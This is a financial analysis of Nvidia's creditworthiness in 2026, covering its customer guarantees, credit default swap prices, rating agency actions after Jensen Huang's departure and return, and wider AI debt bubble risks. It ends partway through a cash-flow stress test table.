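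The six investment firms are supposed to raise outside money and judge each project for themselves. Nvidia may promise to cover part of the loss if a project's equipment or buildings are worth less than planned. Mark (2026), in *Nvidia is the lender because banks will not do it alone*, reposted a social media claim that this support could extend to a quarter of the deals, or $125 billion if they total $500 billion. In its filing, Nvidia says only that any support would be "limited".

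Nvidia will also support nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for a second AI developer. Kress didn't name the developer or give a dollar amount. At the Ohio rate, the support would be about $49 billion, but the terms may be quite different.

### The price of insuring Nvidia's debt

Investors began trading credit default swaps on Nvidia actively only in November 2025. The table gives prices for insuring its debt for five years.

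| Date | Price (basis points a year) | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | About 40 | $40,000 |
| 24 July 2026 | About 68 | $68,000 |
| 27 July 2026, highest point | 82 | $82,000 |
| Late August 2026 | About 83 | $83,000 |

The 24 July figure is calculated from the next trading day's rise of about 14 basis points. The late August figure comes from Mark's blog post and is the least reliable of the four.

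The June price of insuring Nvidia's debt was close to the 35-basis-point spread on its new five-year bond, so the two markets priced the company's credit risk about the same at the time of the sale.

On Monday 27 July, the price of the swaps had its largest intraday rise since active trading began, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. But two-thirds of the increase since June had already happened by the previous Friday. The SK announcement and the reports about OpenAI can explain Monday's jump, but not most of the earlier rise.

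Part of the rise was industry-wide. Swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the chip maker Broadcom also reached records within a few days. 龙's *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级* gives 67 basis points for Alphabet and 215 for Oracle on the Monday. Nvidia's highest price was only 15 basis points above Alphabet's, although Alphabet was rated one step higher and hadn't guaranteed OpenAI's rent.

In August Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee for less than half the amount reported in July, but the price of insuring Nvidia's debt apparently stayed near its record. It should have fallen if fear of that one guarantee had caused the July rise. The price may have stayed high because Nvidia also announced support for the second AI developer and the plan with the investment firms in August.

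Investors were still buying insurance on other AI companies' debt in October. The price of Nvidia's credit default swaps rose again in November, around the time Huang left and returned.

A higher swap price can make new borrowing more expensive, because lenders look at the swaps when deciding what spread to ask for. If Nvidia's spreads had risen by 42 basis points between June and 27 July, as its swaps did, another $25 billion bond sale would have cost it an extra $105 million a year.

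### Other reasons for the swaps to rise

Taken literally, 82 basis points implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year, or 4% over three years, again assuming that lenders lose 60% in a default. That is roughly the historical rate for companies rated BB. Nvidia was rated AA and had plenty of cash, so it is hard to believe that investors thought it was that risky.

Hedging is probably part of the explanation. A bank that lends money to build the Ohio data centres relies partly on Nvidia's guarantee. If it already has other business with Nvidia, the loan may bring it to its internal limit for exposure to one company. Buying swaps lets the bank make the loan and pass some of the Nvidia risk to somebody else. Each new guarantee can therefore create demand for insurance, even from lenders who trust Nvidia.

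Some buyers may want protection against a general fall in AI spending, and others may expect the price to go up. A fund that insured $10 million of debt at 40 basis points in June and sold the contract at 82 in July would have made a little under $200,000 without any default.

These purchases can move the price a lot in a thin market. Nvidia's swaps had been trading actively for only about eight months by July, and the company had just $8.5 billion of bonds outstanding before the June sale. If few dealers are willing to sell insurance, one large order can push up the price for everyone.

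But banks' hedging can itself reflect growing risk. They need more insurance on Nvidia when more of the money they are owed depends on it, as happens when Nvidia gives more guarantees. The rise in the price of that insurance is some evidence that lenders were becoming more dependent on one company, but poor evidence that investors expected a default.

### The critics' case

Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, mocked the OpenAI talks as money going round and round. Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, asked why Nvidia needed to guarantee financing for the chips it sells. 研外之意, in *英伟达的AI账本*, quotes both and describes a loop in which Nvidia's guarantee helps OpenAI get a data centre, OpenAI fills it with Nvidia's chips, and the sales help Nvidia guarantee more projects.

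Some of the criticism counts sums beyond those in the signed contracts. 研外之意 warns that Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI could reach $600 billion, the total of the $250 billion guarantee and the $350 billion of chip financing. By the end of August, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion, none of it for chips.

The more serious objection is that customer financing makes it hard to tell how much demand there really is. Kress expected AI developers that need Nvidia's financial support to contribute about a quarter of its business next year. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, including its forecast for the last quarter. If revenue then grows by 70%, as the company predicted in August, a quarter of that year's total would be around $180 billion. Some of those customers would buy chips without Nvidia's help, since the second AI developer has already secured a lot of capacity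 on its own. Nobody outside these companies can work out how much of the $180 billion would remain without Nvidia's support.

财联社 quoted Sal Naro, a bond investor at Coherence Credit Strategies, as saying that opaque off-balance-sheet deals could lead to rating downgrades. Nvidia's bondholders have particular reason to care because their contracts don't limit the company's guarantees. These guarantees add to bondholders' risk, but only shareholders gain if chip sales rise as a result.

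### Huang's answer

Huang has called the charge that Nvidia's financing of its customers is circular "ridiculous", according to Stan. On the August call he argued that the AI developers have real customers, sell their services at a profit and would earn more if they had more chips. He called investing in them a once-in-a-generation opportunity and said his only regret was that he hadn't invested "more and sooner".

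Kress said that the developers were growing faster than their finances could support. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said, adding that Nvidia expected the developers to become the largest technology companies in history. She also said that Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use its systems if one customer failed.

Huang and Kress have a good point about demand in 2026, because Nvidia had little reason to create artificial demand for its chips when it couldn't make enough of them. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue could double in its next financial year, but the company expected to have enough supply for growth of only about 70%. It expected the shortage to last at least until January 2028.

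But the Ohio guarantee begins after that and lasts for 20 years. It makes more sense as a way to secure sales for a time when chips may no longer be scarce, because it gives Nvidia almost exclusive use of a very large OpenAI site. A Bank of America analyst pointed out on the call that OpenAI is designing its own chip. Huang replied that Nvidia's systems can do many more kinds of work than such chips, and that he was confident the developers would keep buying from Nvidia.

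In his blog post, Mark reasonably asks why lenders won't finance the developers without Nvidia if the developers are so profitable. Lenders may hesitate because they have to judge OpenAI's prospects for 20 years, and strong sales in 2026 are little evidence of how it will be doing in 2045. Nvidia can't predict that either, but it is taking a risk that ordinary lenders won't take alone because, unlike them, it makes money on the chips.

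Kress was less convincing when she called the nearly $50 billion invested in AI developers "a small fraction" of expected free cash flow over the same period. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes of all kinds, about 60% of its free cash flow. Moving systems to other customers, as Kress described, would protect Nvidia if one developer failed while the rest of the industry was thriving, but much less in a general slump.

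### Lucent and Nortel

The usual historical comparison for Nvidia's deals is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Aleksandar Tomic, an associate dean at Boston College, made this comparison, according to 研外之意. Lucent and Nortel, the largest North American makers of telephone and internet equipment, lent young phone companies money to buy that equipment. By 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion of financing and Nortel about $3.1 billion.

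One borrower was Winstar, which offered wireless connections to office buildings. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and many other young phone companies failed around the same time. Lucent lost loan repayments and future orders. By 2002 its yearly revenue had fallen by more than half and Nortel's by about two-thirds, though bad loans were only one of the causes.

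The table compares the size of the promises.

| | Promised support for customers | Revenue over a year | Promises as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | About $8.1 billion | About $34 billion | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | About $3.1 billion | About $30 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | Up to $189.5 billion | $303 billion | 63% |

Nvidia's figure covers promised investments, capacity, leases and guarantees, but not the stakes it already owns. Its revenue is for the twelve months to 26 July.

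Nvidia has promised far more relative to its revenue than Lucent did, but its largest promise lasts two decades and may never cost it anything, whereas Lucent's customers could draw much of their money within a few years. Nvidia can also afford much larger losses. It made $117 billion of operating profit in six months, more than 60% of everything it had promised. Lucent had promised several times its yearly net profit, and its business generated little cash even during the boom.

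The products differ too. Phone companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and much of it stayed unused for years. Kress says Nvidia's chips are in full use at every cloud company it supplies, though she has an interest in saying so. But fibre can sit unused for years and still work well, while AI chips lose value as better ones appear, so idle chips would be worth much less by the time demand recovered.

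The comparison with Lucent is strongest on how losses can pile up. If its customers failed, Nvidia would lose their orders and have to pay for their failures at the same time. Lucent faced this within about three years of its deal with Winstar. Nvidia can't owe anything on its largest guarantee until the first Ohio data centre is ready, which it doesn't expect before 2028.

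## Huang's departure and return, and S&P's warning of a downgrade, November and December 2026

Jensen Huang left Nvidia on 12 November 2026 and returned as chief executive eleven days later. Moody's lowered its outlook on the company's rating after he left, and S&P warned of a downgrade after he returned. Both agencies were worried about how Nvidia's board supervised the company and its founder, though neither doubted that Nvidia could pay its debts.

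### The events of November

Nvidia announced that its board had opened an independent investigation on 8 November because of news reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The company said the independent directors then hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm.

Huang stepped down on the Thursday amid growing pressure over extramarital affairs, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Most accounts describe a resignation, but Spivak wrote in *Nvidia CEO Exit Hit Bonds and Gold Harder Than Stocks. Why?* (2026) that the board removed him. Colette Kress became interim chief executive and remained finance chief.

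Kress was in charge when Nvidia published its October-quarter results on 17 November. The board decided to reinstate Huang on 22 November and announced the decision the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026). It had earlier said it did not intend to bring him back, as *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately* (Holt, 2026) notes.

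In that announcement, NVIDIA said the vote was unanimous and the board was satisfied with Huang's candour. It added that, based on input from senior levels of the US government, the board was confident his return posed no risk to national security. President Trump publicly approved of the decision the same day.

The allegations behind these events remain partly unresolved. A technology executive who had a relationship with Huang was suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, according to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026), a news agency report. It was also unclear whether the relationship had played any part in the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. On 25 November the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials had found no evidence that Beijing had directed the executive to spy on Huang, but this doesn't settle the question about the chips.

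The table sets the main events beside the price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years with credit default swaps.

| Date | Event | Swap price (basis points) | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Day before Huang leaves | About 141 | – |
| 12 November | Huang leaves, Kress becomes interim chief executive | – | Down nearly 20% at one point, over 4% at the close |
| 17 November | October-quarter results | – | – |
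| 18 November | Moody's lowers its outlook from positive to stable | 121 | – |
| 23 November | Nvidia announces Huang's return | – | Rose sharply |
| 25 November | S&P puts the AA rating on CreditWatch negative | About 147 | Down more than 7% |

### S&P's reasons

S&P mainly criticized Nvidia's board, writing that "the long tenure of certain board members may have compromised their independence" (quoted in Slashdot's *S&P Warns Nvidia's Board May Be Compromised*, 2026). Directors who have worked with a founder for decades may find it hard to overrule him. S&P also thought that Nvidia's governance might not have kept up with the company's rapid growth and importance.

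S&P's point about the board was how long some directors had served. Slashdot's headline calls the board "compromised", which in a story about foreign spies suggests something S&P did not allege. The headline of Morales (2026), *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*, cuts the same quotation so that the directors seem to have compromised themselves.

S&P also questioned how effectively the board enforced Nvidia's code of conduct, and did not think Huang's return had answered that question. The order of events supports S&P, because the board declared itself satisfied with Huang's candour while its own investigation was still going on. A lender could fairly ask what purpose the investigation served, although the directors had a reason to hurry, since a long search for a new chief executive would also have carried risks.

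According to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia had no board chair or chief compliance officer when the inquiry began. By the time Huang returned, Harvey Jones was chair and the company was starting to look for a chief compliance officer. That officer will report to a board committee, which should make it easier to challenge the chief executive.

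Nvidia's dependence on Huang was a further risk. S&P cited the negative news about him. Moody's explained the problem more fully, pointing out that Nvidia had no formal succession plan and that its growth strategy relied on a huge network of relationships across the AI industry, as 凤凰网's *什么信号？穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026) reported. Huang had said in January that "there will never be one like me". Buyers of the June bonds due in 2056 are depending on a capable successor, because Huang is 63 and would be 93 by then.

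S&P's last concern was possible violations of export controls, the US rules on which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. Baystreet.ca's *Why Nvidia's AA Credit Rating Is on Credit Watch Negative* reported that questions about such violations had exposed weaknesses in Nvidia's management and governance. A proven violation could bring fines and tighter limits on sales. Changes in the rules can also be expensive, and one led to a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 on chips meant for China. Moody's noted that the US Commerce Department had proposed closer checks on customers who use advanced chips remotely through the cloud.

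Nvidia has responded by setting up a board committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security. Baystreet.ca places this after Huang's return, but Moody's mentioned the new committee on 18 November, so Nvidia must have set it up before he returned.

### How far the rating could fall

S&P said it could lower Nvidia's rating within 90 days, or by 23 February 2027. It expected to cut the rating by no more than one step, from AA to AA-, unless investigations or other disclosures damaged the company's reputation or business prospects. The trend.at report calls a downgrade very likely, while Reuters says only that S&P "could" make one.

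The expected cut is small because Nvidia's business has done better than S&P assumed when it gave the company its AA rating. In June S&P projected revenue of $394 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia is on course for about $424 billion. Weak oversight makes unexpected problems more likely, but it doesn't reduce the revenue or cash Nvidia already has. Proof that Nvidia had broken export rules could reduce them, which is presumably why S&P left room for a larger cut.

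A one-step cut would only undo the upgrade that S&P made four days before the bond sale. Nvidia would still be six steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds wouldn't have to sell. The cut probably wouldn't affect Nvidia's commercial paper either, because S&P rated the company's short-term debt A-1+ both before and after the June upgrade.

Shareholders' losses on 25 November were heading for more than $250 billion, ten times what Nvidia had borrowed in June. Slightly higher interest on future debt can't explain a fall of that size. Shareholders were more likely worried about what the investigations might find, though one day's share price is weak evidence of their reasons.

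### Moody's position

Moody's rated Nvidia Aa1, one step higher than S&P did. It kept that rating and its positive outlook in August, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认英伟达Aa1评级 展望积极* (2026). The price of insuring Nvidia's debt had doubled by then, but Moody's did not change the outlook until Huang left.

On 18 November Moody's lowered Nvidia's outlook to stable and said that an upgrade to its top rating was unlikely for the next 12 to 18 months, according to El Financiero's *Nvidia pierde perspectiva positiva en su calificación crediticia tras salida de Huang* (2026). Moody's expected a new chief executive to need time to review the business, and thought that Nvidia's strategy and financial policy might change as a result. It also warned that the government's inquiry into the events behind Huang's resignation could distract managers. But it confirmed Nvidia's Aa1 rating and the Prime-1 rating for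 its commercial paper, Moody's highest for short-term debt.

A week later, on the day of S&P's warning, Moody's said Huang's return eased the near-term uncertainty and removed the risk of having to install a new leader. Moody's did not restore the positive outlook, however, and said uncertainty about governance and regulation persisted. S&P was more concerned with what the episode had revealed about the board.

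If S&P does cut the rating to AA- and Moody's does nothing, the agencies will be two steps apart.

Moody's could still act for its own reasons. It rates Nvidia Aa1 on the assumption that the company will hold far more cash than debt and return about half its free cash flow to shareholders in the long run. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia returned $45 billion of its $70 billion in free cash flow, or about 65%. Its cash and debt securities exceeded its bonds by $41.8 billion in April but by only $23.1 billion in July. Half a year is too short to establish a long-run pattern, and Nvidia's profits were still growing fast, but those figures were moving away from what Moody's expects.

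### Why the swaps fell when Huang left

The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt fell after Huang's departure, to 121 basis points on 18 November, about 20 lower than a week earlier. 凤凰网 reported that traders thought Nvidia might borrow less without him. A more cautious chief executive might also have signed fewer guarantees for customers, which would have suited bondholders.

The price then rose to about 147 by 25 November. The rise fits the traders' explanation, but S&P published its warning the same day, and two prices a week apart are not enough to separate the warning's effect from that of Huang's return.

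Nearly all of the increase since June came before Huang left. The price rose from about 40 basis points at the time of the bond sale to about 141 on 11 November. The scandal may have caused some of that rise, since the board's investigation had been public for three days. The rest dates from the summer, when reports of Nvidia's support for its customers pushed the price to 82.

Again assuming a 60% loss, a price of 147 basis points implies a default chance of about 2.5% a year, or 7% over three years. Historically, that is between the default rates of companies rated BB and B, while S&P was considering lowering Nvidia's rating from AA to AA-. As in July, hedging probably accounts for much of the difference.

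### What the June bonds are worth now

Since June, Nvidia's swaps have received much more attention as a measure of its credit than its bond spreads have. The five-year bond sold at a spread of 35 basis points in June, when the five-year swap cost about 40. The swap has since risen by 107 basis points. If the bond's spread had risen as much, it would now be 142.

The bond's spread has probably risen less than that. In theory, traders keep the two prices close. If the bond still had a spread of 35 basis points while the swap cost 147, a trader could sell insurance for 147, borrow the bond and sell it, and put the proceeds into Treasury bonds. After paying the 35 basis points by which the bond's yield exceeds that of Treasuries, the trader would make about 112 a year. In a default, the gain on the borrowed bond would roughly cover the insurance payout. But the trader has to find bonds to borrow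 and tie up capital for years, so a gap can last.

An increase of 50 basis points is therefore a reasonable example, though not a market quotation. The table shows how it would affect four of the seven series if Treasury yields were the same as in June. The calculation uses each bond's full original term, so the losses in December would be slightly smaller because the bonds have less time left.

| Series | Price in June | Price with a spread 50 basis points wider | Change | Loss on $10 million of bonds |
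|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99.957% | 99.01% | −0.9% | $94,000 |
| 5 years | 99.810% | 97.63% | −2.2% | $218,000 |
| 10 years | 99.821% | 96.01% | −3.8% | $381,000 |
| 30 years | 99.957% | 93.13% | −6.8% | $682,000 |

The ten-year bond's price per $100 of face value comes from the same formula as in June, with a yield of 5.473% instead of 4.973%:

2.475/1.027365 + 2.475/1.027365² + … + (2.475 + 100)/1.027365²⁰ = 96.01

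A fund that owns $10 million of the ten-year bond receives $495,000 of interest a year, so it would need about nine months of interest to make up for the fall in price. A holder of the thirty-year bond would need more than fourteen months. Across all seven series, investors would lose about $830 million, but only on paper if they keep the bonds until they mature, provided that Nvidia pays.

Insuring the bonds with credit-default swaps would be a poor deal for most holders. In June the five-year bond paid $35,000 a year more than a Treasury bond for every $10 million invested. A June buyer who now insured that $10 million would spend $147,000 a year on the swap, and would have done better to buy the Treasury bond.

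Rising Treasury yields may have cost holders more than the change in Nvidia's own credit. Spivak reported that bonds fell along with gold and major currencies on the day Huang left, and that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by 56 basis points in 2027. If Treasury yields and the spread each rose by half a percentage point, the ten-year bond would lose about 7.5% of its value.

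### What Nvidia pays on old and new debt

Nvidia's interest on the June bonds stays at $1.21 billion a year whatever happens to its rating, because the coupons are fixed.

If Nvidia sold another $25 billion of bonds in the same mix of maturities, with spreads 50 basis points wider and Treasury yields as they were in June, it would pay an extra $125 million a year in interest. It earned that much operating profit in a little over four hours in the July quarter. Even if spreads had risen by the full 107 basis points, the extra interest would be only about $268 million a year.

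A downgrade alone would probably account for only a small part of this, since Nvidia's spreads have not closely followed its ratings.

If the contract for a new bond sale let the banks pull out over a downgrade, as the June contract did, a downgrade by S&P between signing and delivery could upset the sale. That gap was only three days in June, and Nvidia could avoid the risk by waiting for S&P's decision before selling.

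### Possible changes to the board

Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* that Huang's return brought the directors under more scrutiny. The news site Semafor has since reported that Nvidia may add or replace directors, according to Pritchard (2026) in *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up*. Pritchard counts eleven people on the current board. Nvidia's rating was still on CreditWatch negative at the start of December.

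New directors would most directly address S&P's complaint about long tenures, and Nvidia could appoint some before the 90 days are up. They would do less to address the possible export-control violations. Nvidia has promised to complete the board's investigation but gave no completion date when Huang returned, so S&P may have to decide on the rating before it knows the findings.

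## What the sale shows about an AI debt bubble

Nvidia's bond sale is good evidence that lenders in June 2026 trusted Nvidia to repay them, but weak evidence about AI borrowing as a whole. Nvidia could repay the $25 billion from profits it was already making. Some of the companies that buy or rent its chips can repay their lenders only if their revenue grows very fast or they keep raising money.

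### What would count as a debt bubble

A debt bubble is a large body of loans that borrowers can repay only if new lending or very fast growth continues. An investor can test for one by comparing what each borrower already earns with what it owes.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% to buy chips that last five years. It would have to pay about $2.37 billion a year to clear the debt by the time it needs new chips.

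| Yearly earnings after running costs | Can the company repay within five years? |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | Yes, from what it already earns |
| $1.5 billion | Only if its earnings grow by about 24% a year |
| $0.5 billion | Only if its earnings grow by almost 90% a year, and it needs new money to pay the first year's interest |

The economist Hyman Minsky called the kind of borrowing in the bottom row "Ponzi finance", because the borrower needs new money just to pay interest. A few such loans exist at any time, but they become a bubble when they make up a large part of a market.

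The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, the yearly payment rises to $3.74 billion, and even the company that earns $3 billion cannot cover it.

High share prices are a separate matter from a debt bubble, because shareholders can lose a great deal while lenders still get all their money back. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq stock index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, yet the Bank of England saw no significant effect on broader financial markets.

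Heavy borrowing can also be affordable. A power company may owe several times its yearly profit and still be a safe borrower, because its customers pay their bills every month.

### How investors and economists read the sale

Some investors saw the demand as ordinary for a very strong borrower. Lauren Wagandt of the fund manager T. Rowe Price pointed to Nvidia's unusual credit quality and how rarely it sells bonds. WinBuzzer's *Nvidia Bond Sale Tests AI Debt Demand as Orders Hit $85B* (2026) reported that Andy Li of the research firm CreditSights thought Nvidia was strong enough to need little marketing.

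WinBuzzer also suggested a way to check this. If the next big AI borrower had to pay a spread above 65 basis points, Nvidia's low spread would reflect its own strength and not just enthusiasm for AI. Eight days later SpaceX paid a spread of 140 basis points on its ten-year bond, so Wagandt and Li were probably right about Nvidia. But if investors bought Nvidia's bonds because of the company's own strength, their orders are a poor guide to how they would treat weaker AI companies.

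Other evidence suggests that lenders were charging too little for the risk. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, compared private loans to AI companies with those to other borrowers. The average spreads were almost the same, at 6.2 percentage points for AI companies and 6.1 for other borrowers, although the AI loans were nearly twice as large. The difference remained insignificant after the economists allowed for loan terms and the borrowers' age and location.

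Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as average risks while shareholders expected exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating the profits. Both could also have been right, because a company can have an average chance of failing and a small chance of enormous success, from which only its shareholders would gain.

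Their study covers private loans made before Nvidia's sale. The argument is harder to make about Nvidia because its spreads in June were already higher than past default rates would justify.

The spread was thin, though, for an investor who might have to sell early. If the spread on the ten-year bond rose by 6 or 7 basis points, the fall in the bond's price would wipe out a year of the extra interest it pays over a Treasury bond. On the thirty-year bond, a rise of less than 5 basis points would be enough. Buyers also got no protection against new guarantees, and two months later Nvidia signed one for up to $105 billion. The spread was wide enough for Nvidia's financial condition in June, but arguably not for the risk that it would take on commitments like this one.

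Axios thought $20 billion of new debt was nothing to worry about for a company with so much cash. It also pointed out that Nvidia, as a chipmaker, spends far less on data centres than the large cloud companies, with projected capital spending of $7.95 billion for the financial year. But capital spending is a poor measure of Nvidia's exposure. Its supply commitments reached $390 billion in October, about 49 times as much, and it made them on the assumption that other companies would keep building data centres.

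Tom Murphy, who runs investment-grade credit at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle, worried more about the links between AI companies. WinBuzzer quotes him as saying that "if somebody in that ecosystem is having a problem", the whole thing could be a problem. If a fund owns bonds from Nvidia, Oracle and Meta, a fall in AI spending could hurt all three companies. JPMorgan has created a basket of credit default swaps for investors who want to insure against that shared risk.

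The best argument against worrying too much about an AI debt bubble is that AI borrowers make up a small share of the bond market. Six of them, including Nvidia, account for very roughly 4.8% of the US investment-grade market. If all their bonds lost 10% of their value, a fund that tracks the market would lose about 0.5%.

However, many savers also own AI companies' shares. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses monthly data since 1997 to show that spreads on company bonds tend to widen when US shares fall. Savers who hold AI companies' bonds to offset losses on shares would therefore get less protection than they expect. Murphy's concern applies to the June sale even if Nvidia never misses a payment, because the sale gave investors another $25 billion of debt whose price depends on AI spending.

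### How much AI companies owe

AI borrowing has grown faster than forecasters expected. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated how companies would pay for $2.9 trillion of data centres through 2028, in figures reproduced by the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026). (The IMF, or International Monetary Fund, lends to governments and monitors financial risks.)

| Source of money | Morgan Stanley's estimate through 2028 |
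|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' own cash | $1,400 billion |
| Private credit | $800 billion |
| Private equity, venture capital and other sources | $350 billion |
| Company bonds | $200 billion |
| Securities backed by data centres and their income | $150 billion |

The Bank of England now expects the large cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone, according to Morningstar. That is about 50% more than Morgan Stanley expected all company bonds to contribute over more than three years.

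Estimates of AI's share of the bond market vary with what they count. The Bank of England's $305 billion is about 8% of the year's investment-grade company bonds. The IMF puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024 (Stan, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, 2026). S&P found that the whole technology industry's share of non-financial companies' bonds worldwide rose from 11.6% in 2024 to 16.7% in 2025 (BriefGlance, *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook*, 2026). S&P's figures are probably shares of newly sold bonds, since a share of all existing bonds could hardly change so much in a year.

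Bonds are easier to count than other AI debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes "shadow borrowing", obligations that work like debt but mostly stay off a company's balance sheet. The financing of Meta's data centre in Louisiana is an example. Banks often provide credit lines to the separate companies that borrow for such projects, so problems at a project could also hurt the banks.

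The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI commitments alone. Both can be right because each figure is a minimum. In April, the IMF put the debt of ten large data centre operators at $800 billion, so most of the $4 trillion must be off their balance sheets. Much of it is probably future rent and purchases, for which the companies will get something useful.

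The IMF has also tried to measure circular financing. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 deals made since 2023. In those deals, investors put about $300 billion of equity into AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, and got commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue in return.

"Wrong-way risk" is the IMF's name for the danger that investors lose the value of their stakes and the promised revenue at the same time. The AI companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them owe most of that. These companies are financially weaker than their backers. The $320 billion is the best available starting point for estimating the size of an AI debt bubble, though some of the companies may well earn enough to repay their debts.

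Officials grew more worried during 2026. In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate. In April the IMF described short-lived chips as a business risk for the large cloud companies that would not have major consequences for the financial system. By October it listed a fall in AI-related shares and debt among three main risks to markets, and in November the ECB saw parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles.

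Subprime mortgages were home loans to borrowers with poor credit, and their failure helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Comparing AI debt to these mortgages makes sense for companies with weak finances and hidden debts, but the comparison fits Nvidia badly because its income is more than 200 times its interest expense.

### Whether companies are building too much

The AI boom looks small or large depending on the measure. Aldasoro and colleagues compared it with six earlier investment booms and found that the rise in AI investment, about 1% of US output, was half the rise in technology investment in the 1990s and less than a fifth as large as Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s. But total US investment in information technology, at 5% of output, had already passed its dotcom peak. Their figures run only to mid-2025, and the largest technology companies' capital spending has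 risen by more than three-quarters since that year.

When the earlier booms ended, economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. The slowdown was worst after the dotcom boom, although that boom was one of the smaller ones.

Companies can build too much even if each behaves sensibly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies share a market worth $100 billion in proportion to what they spend on data centres. If each spends $10 billion, each gets $50 billion. If one doubles its spending to $20 billion, its share rises to $67 billion, so it gains $17 billion for an extra $10 billion. When its rival does the same, both are back at $50 billion, having spent an extra $20 billion between them.

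*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models a more elaborate version of this contest. Using company accounts and published deals to set the model's numbers, it estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or around three times if demand responds less to lower prices. In the model, companies that borrow to build early make a bust more likely, and they lose more if it happens because they have to sell specialised chips when few others want them.

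If spending is 1.5 times the best level, a third of it is wasted, which would be about $257 billion of the $770 billion that Goldman Sachs expected the large cloud companies to spend in 2026. Wasted spending doesn't necessarily lead to unpaid loans, though. Alphabet could build twice as many data centres as it needs and still repay its bondholders from advertising revenue.

The IMF examined the danger that chips become outdated too soon. It divided the value of ten large operators' property and equipment by their yearly depreciation and got an average life of about seven years. The most advanced chips could be obsolete within two. If everything lasted three years instead of seven, and the companies borrowed to replace it:

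- their operating profit margins would fall by more than 9 percentage points
- their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion
- the price of insuring that debt would rise by about 60 basis points, from a range of 20 to 160

This is a harsh test, because the seven-year average includes buildings, which last much longer than chips. The companies could also choose to replace less, but they would then buy fewer chips from Nvidia.

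### A stress test for Nvidia

Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion in the October quarter, an annual rate of $310 billion. At that rate, it earned enough in about a day and a half to cover a year's interest on the June bonds, $1.21 billion. Interest on all its bonds is about $1.4 billion a year, assuming it repaid the notes due in September.

As a rough cutoff, suppose Nvidia would struggle to pay its interest if its yearly operating income fell below three times the interest bill. Its operating income would have to fall by almost 99% to reach that point. If its operating expenses and gross margin stayed the same, its revenue would have to fall by 88%. Even Nortel lost only about two-thirds of its revenue after the telecom boom. The same fall would leave Nvidia with operating income of about $79 billion a year, around 55 times its interest.

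That ratio is misleading, because operating income deducts only the cost of the products Nvidia sells. Nvidia also has to pay for parts it has ordered and can't use. If sales collapsed, it could report a profit for a while even as it ran out of cash. Later it would have to write down the unused parts, which would wipe out the profit.

A better test follows the cash for a year, using these assumptions:

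- Revenue falls from the October quarter's annual rate of $463 billion.
- Customers pay what they owed in July, and new unpaid bills shrink in line with sales.
- Nvidia pays suppliers $190 billion. That is just under half its October commitments, about the share of its July commitments that was due within a year.
- Nobody else rents the $36 billion of capacity it has promised to take from AI clouds over about six years, and it has to pay all $3.5 billion of its guarantees for them.
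- It pays no dividends or tax, buys back no shares and makes no new investments.

The last column adds a failure by OpenAI that costs Nvidia 40% of the Ohio guarantee. That loss can't happen before 2028, so the column shows what a later slump might look like if Nvidia's other commitments were still as large as they are now.

| $ billion over one year | Revenue falls by half | Revenue falls by two-thirds | Revenue falls by two-thirds and OpenAI fails |
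|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +231.6 | +154.4 | +154.4 |
| Reduction in customers' unpaid bills | +31.6 | +42.1 | +42.1 |
| Payments to suppliers | −190.0 | −190.0 | −190.0 |
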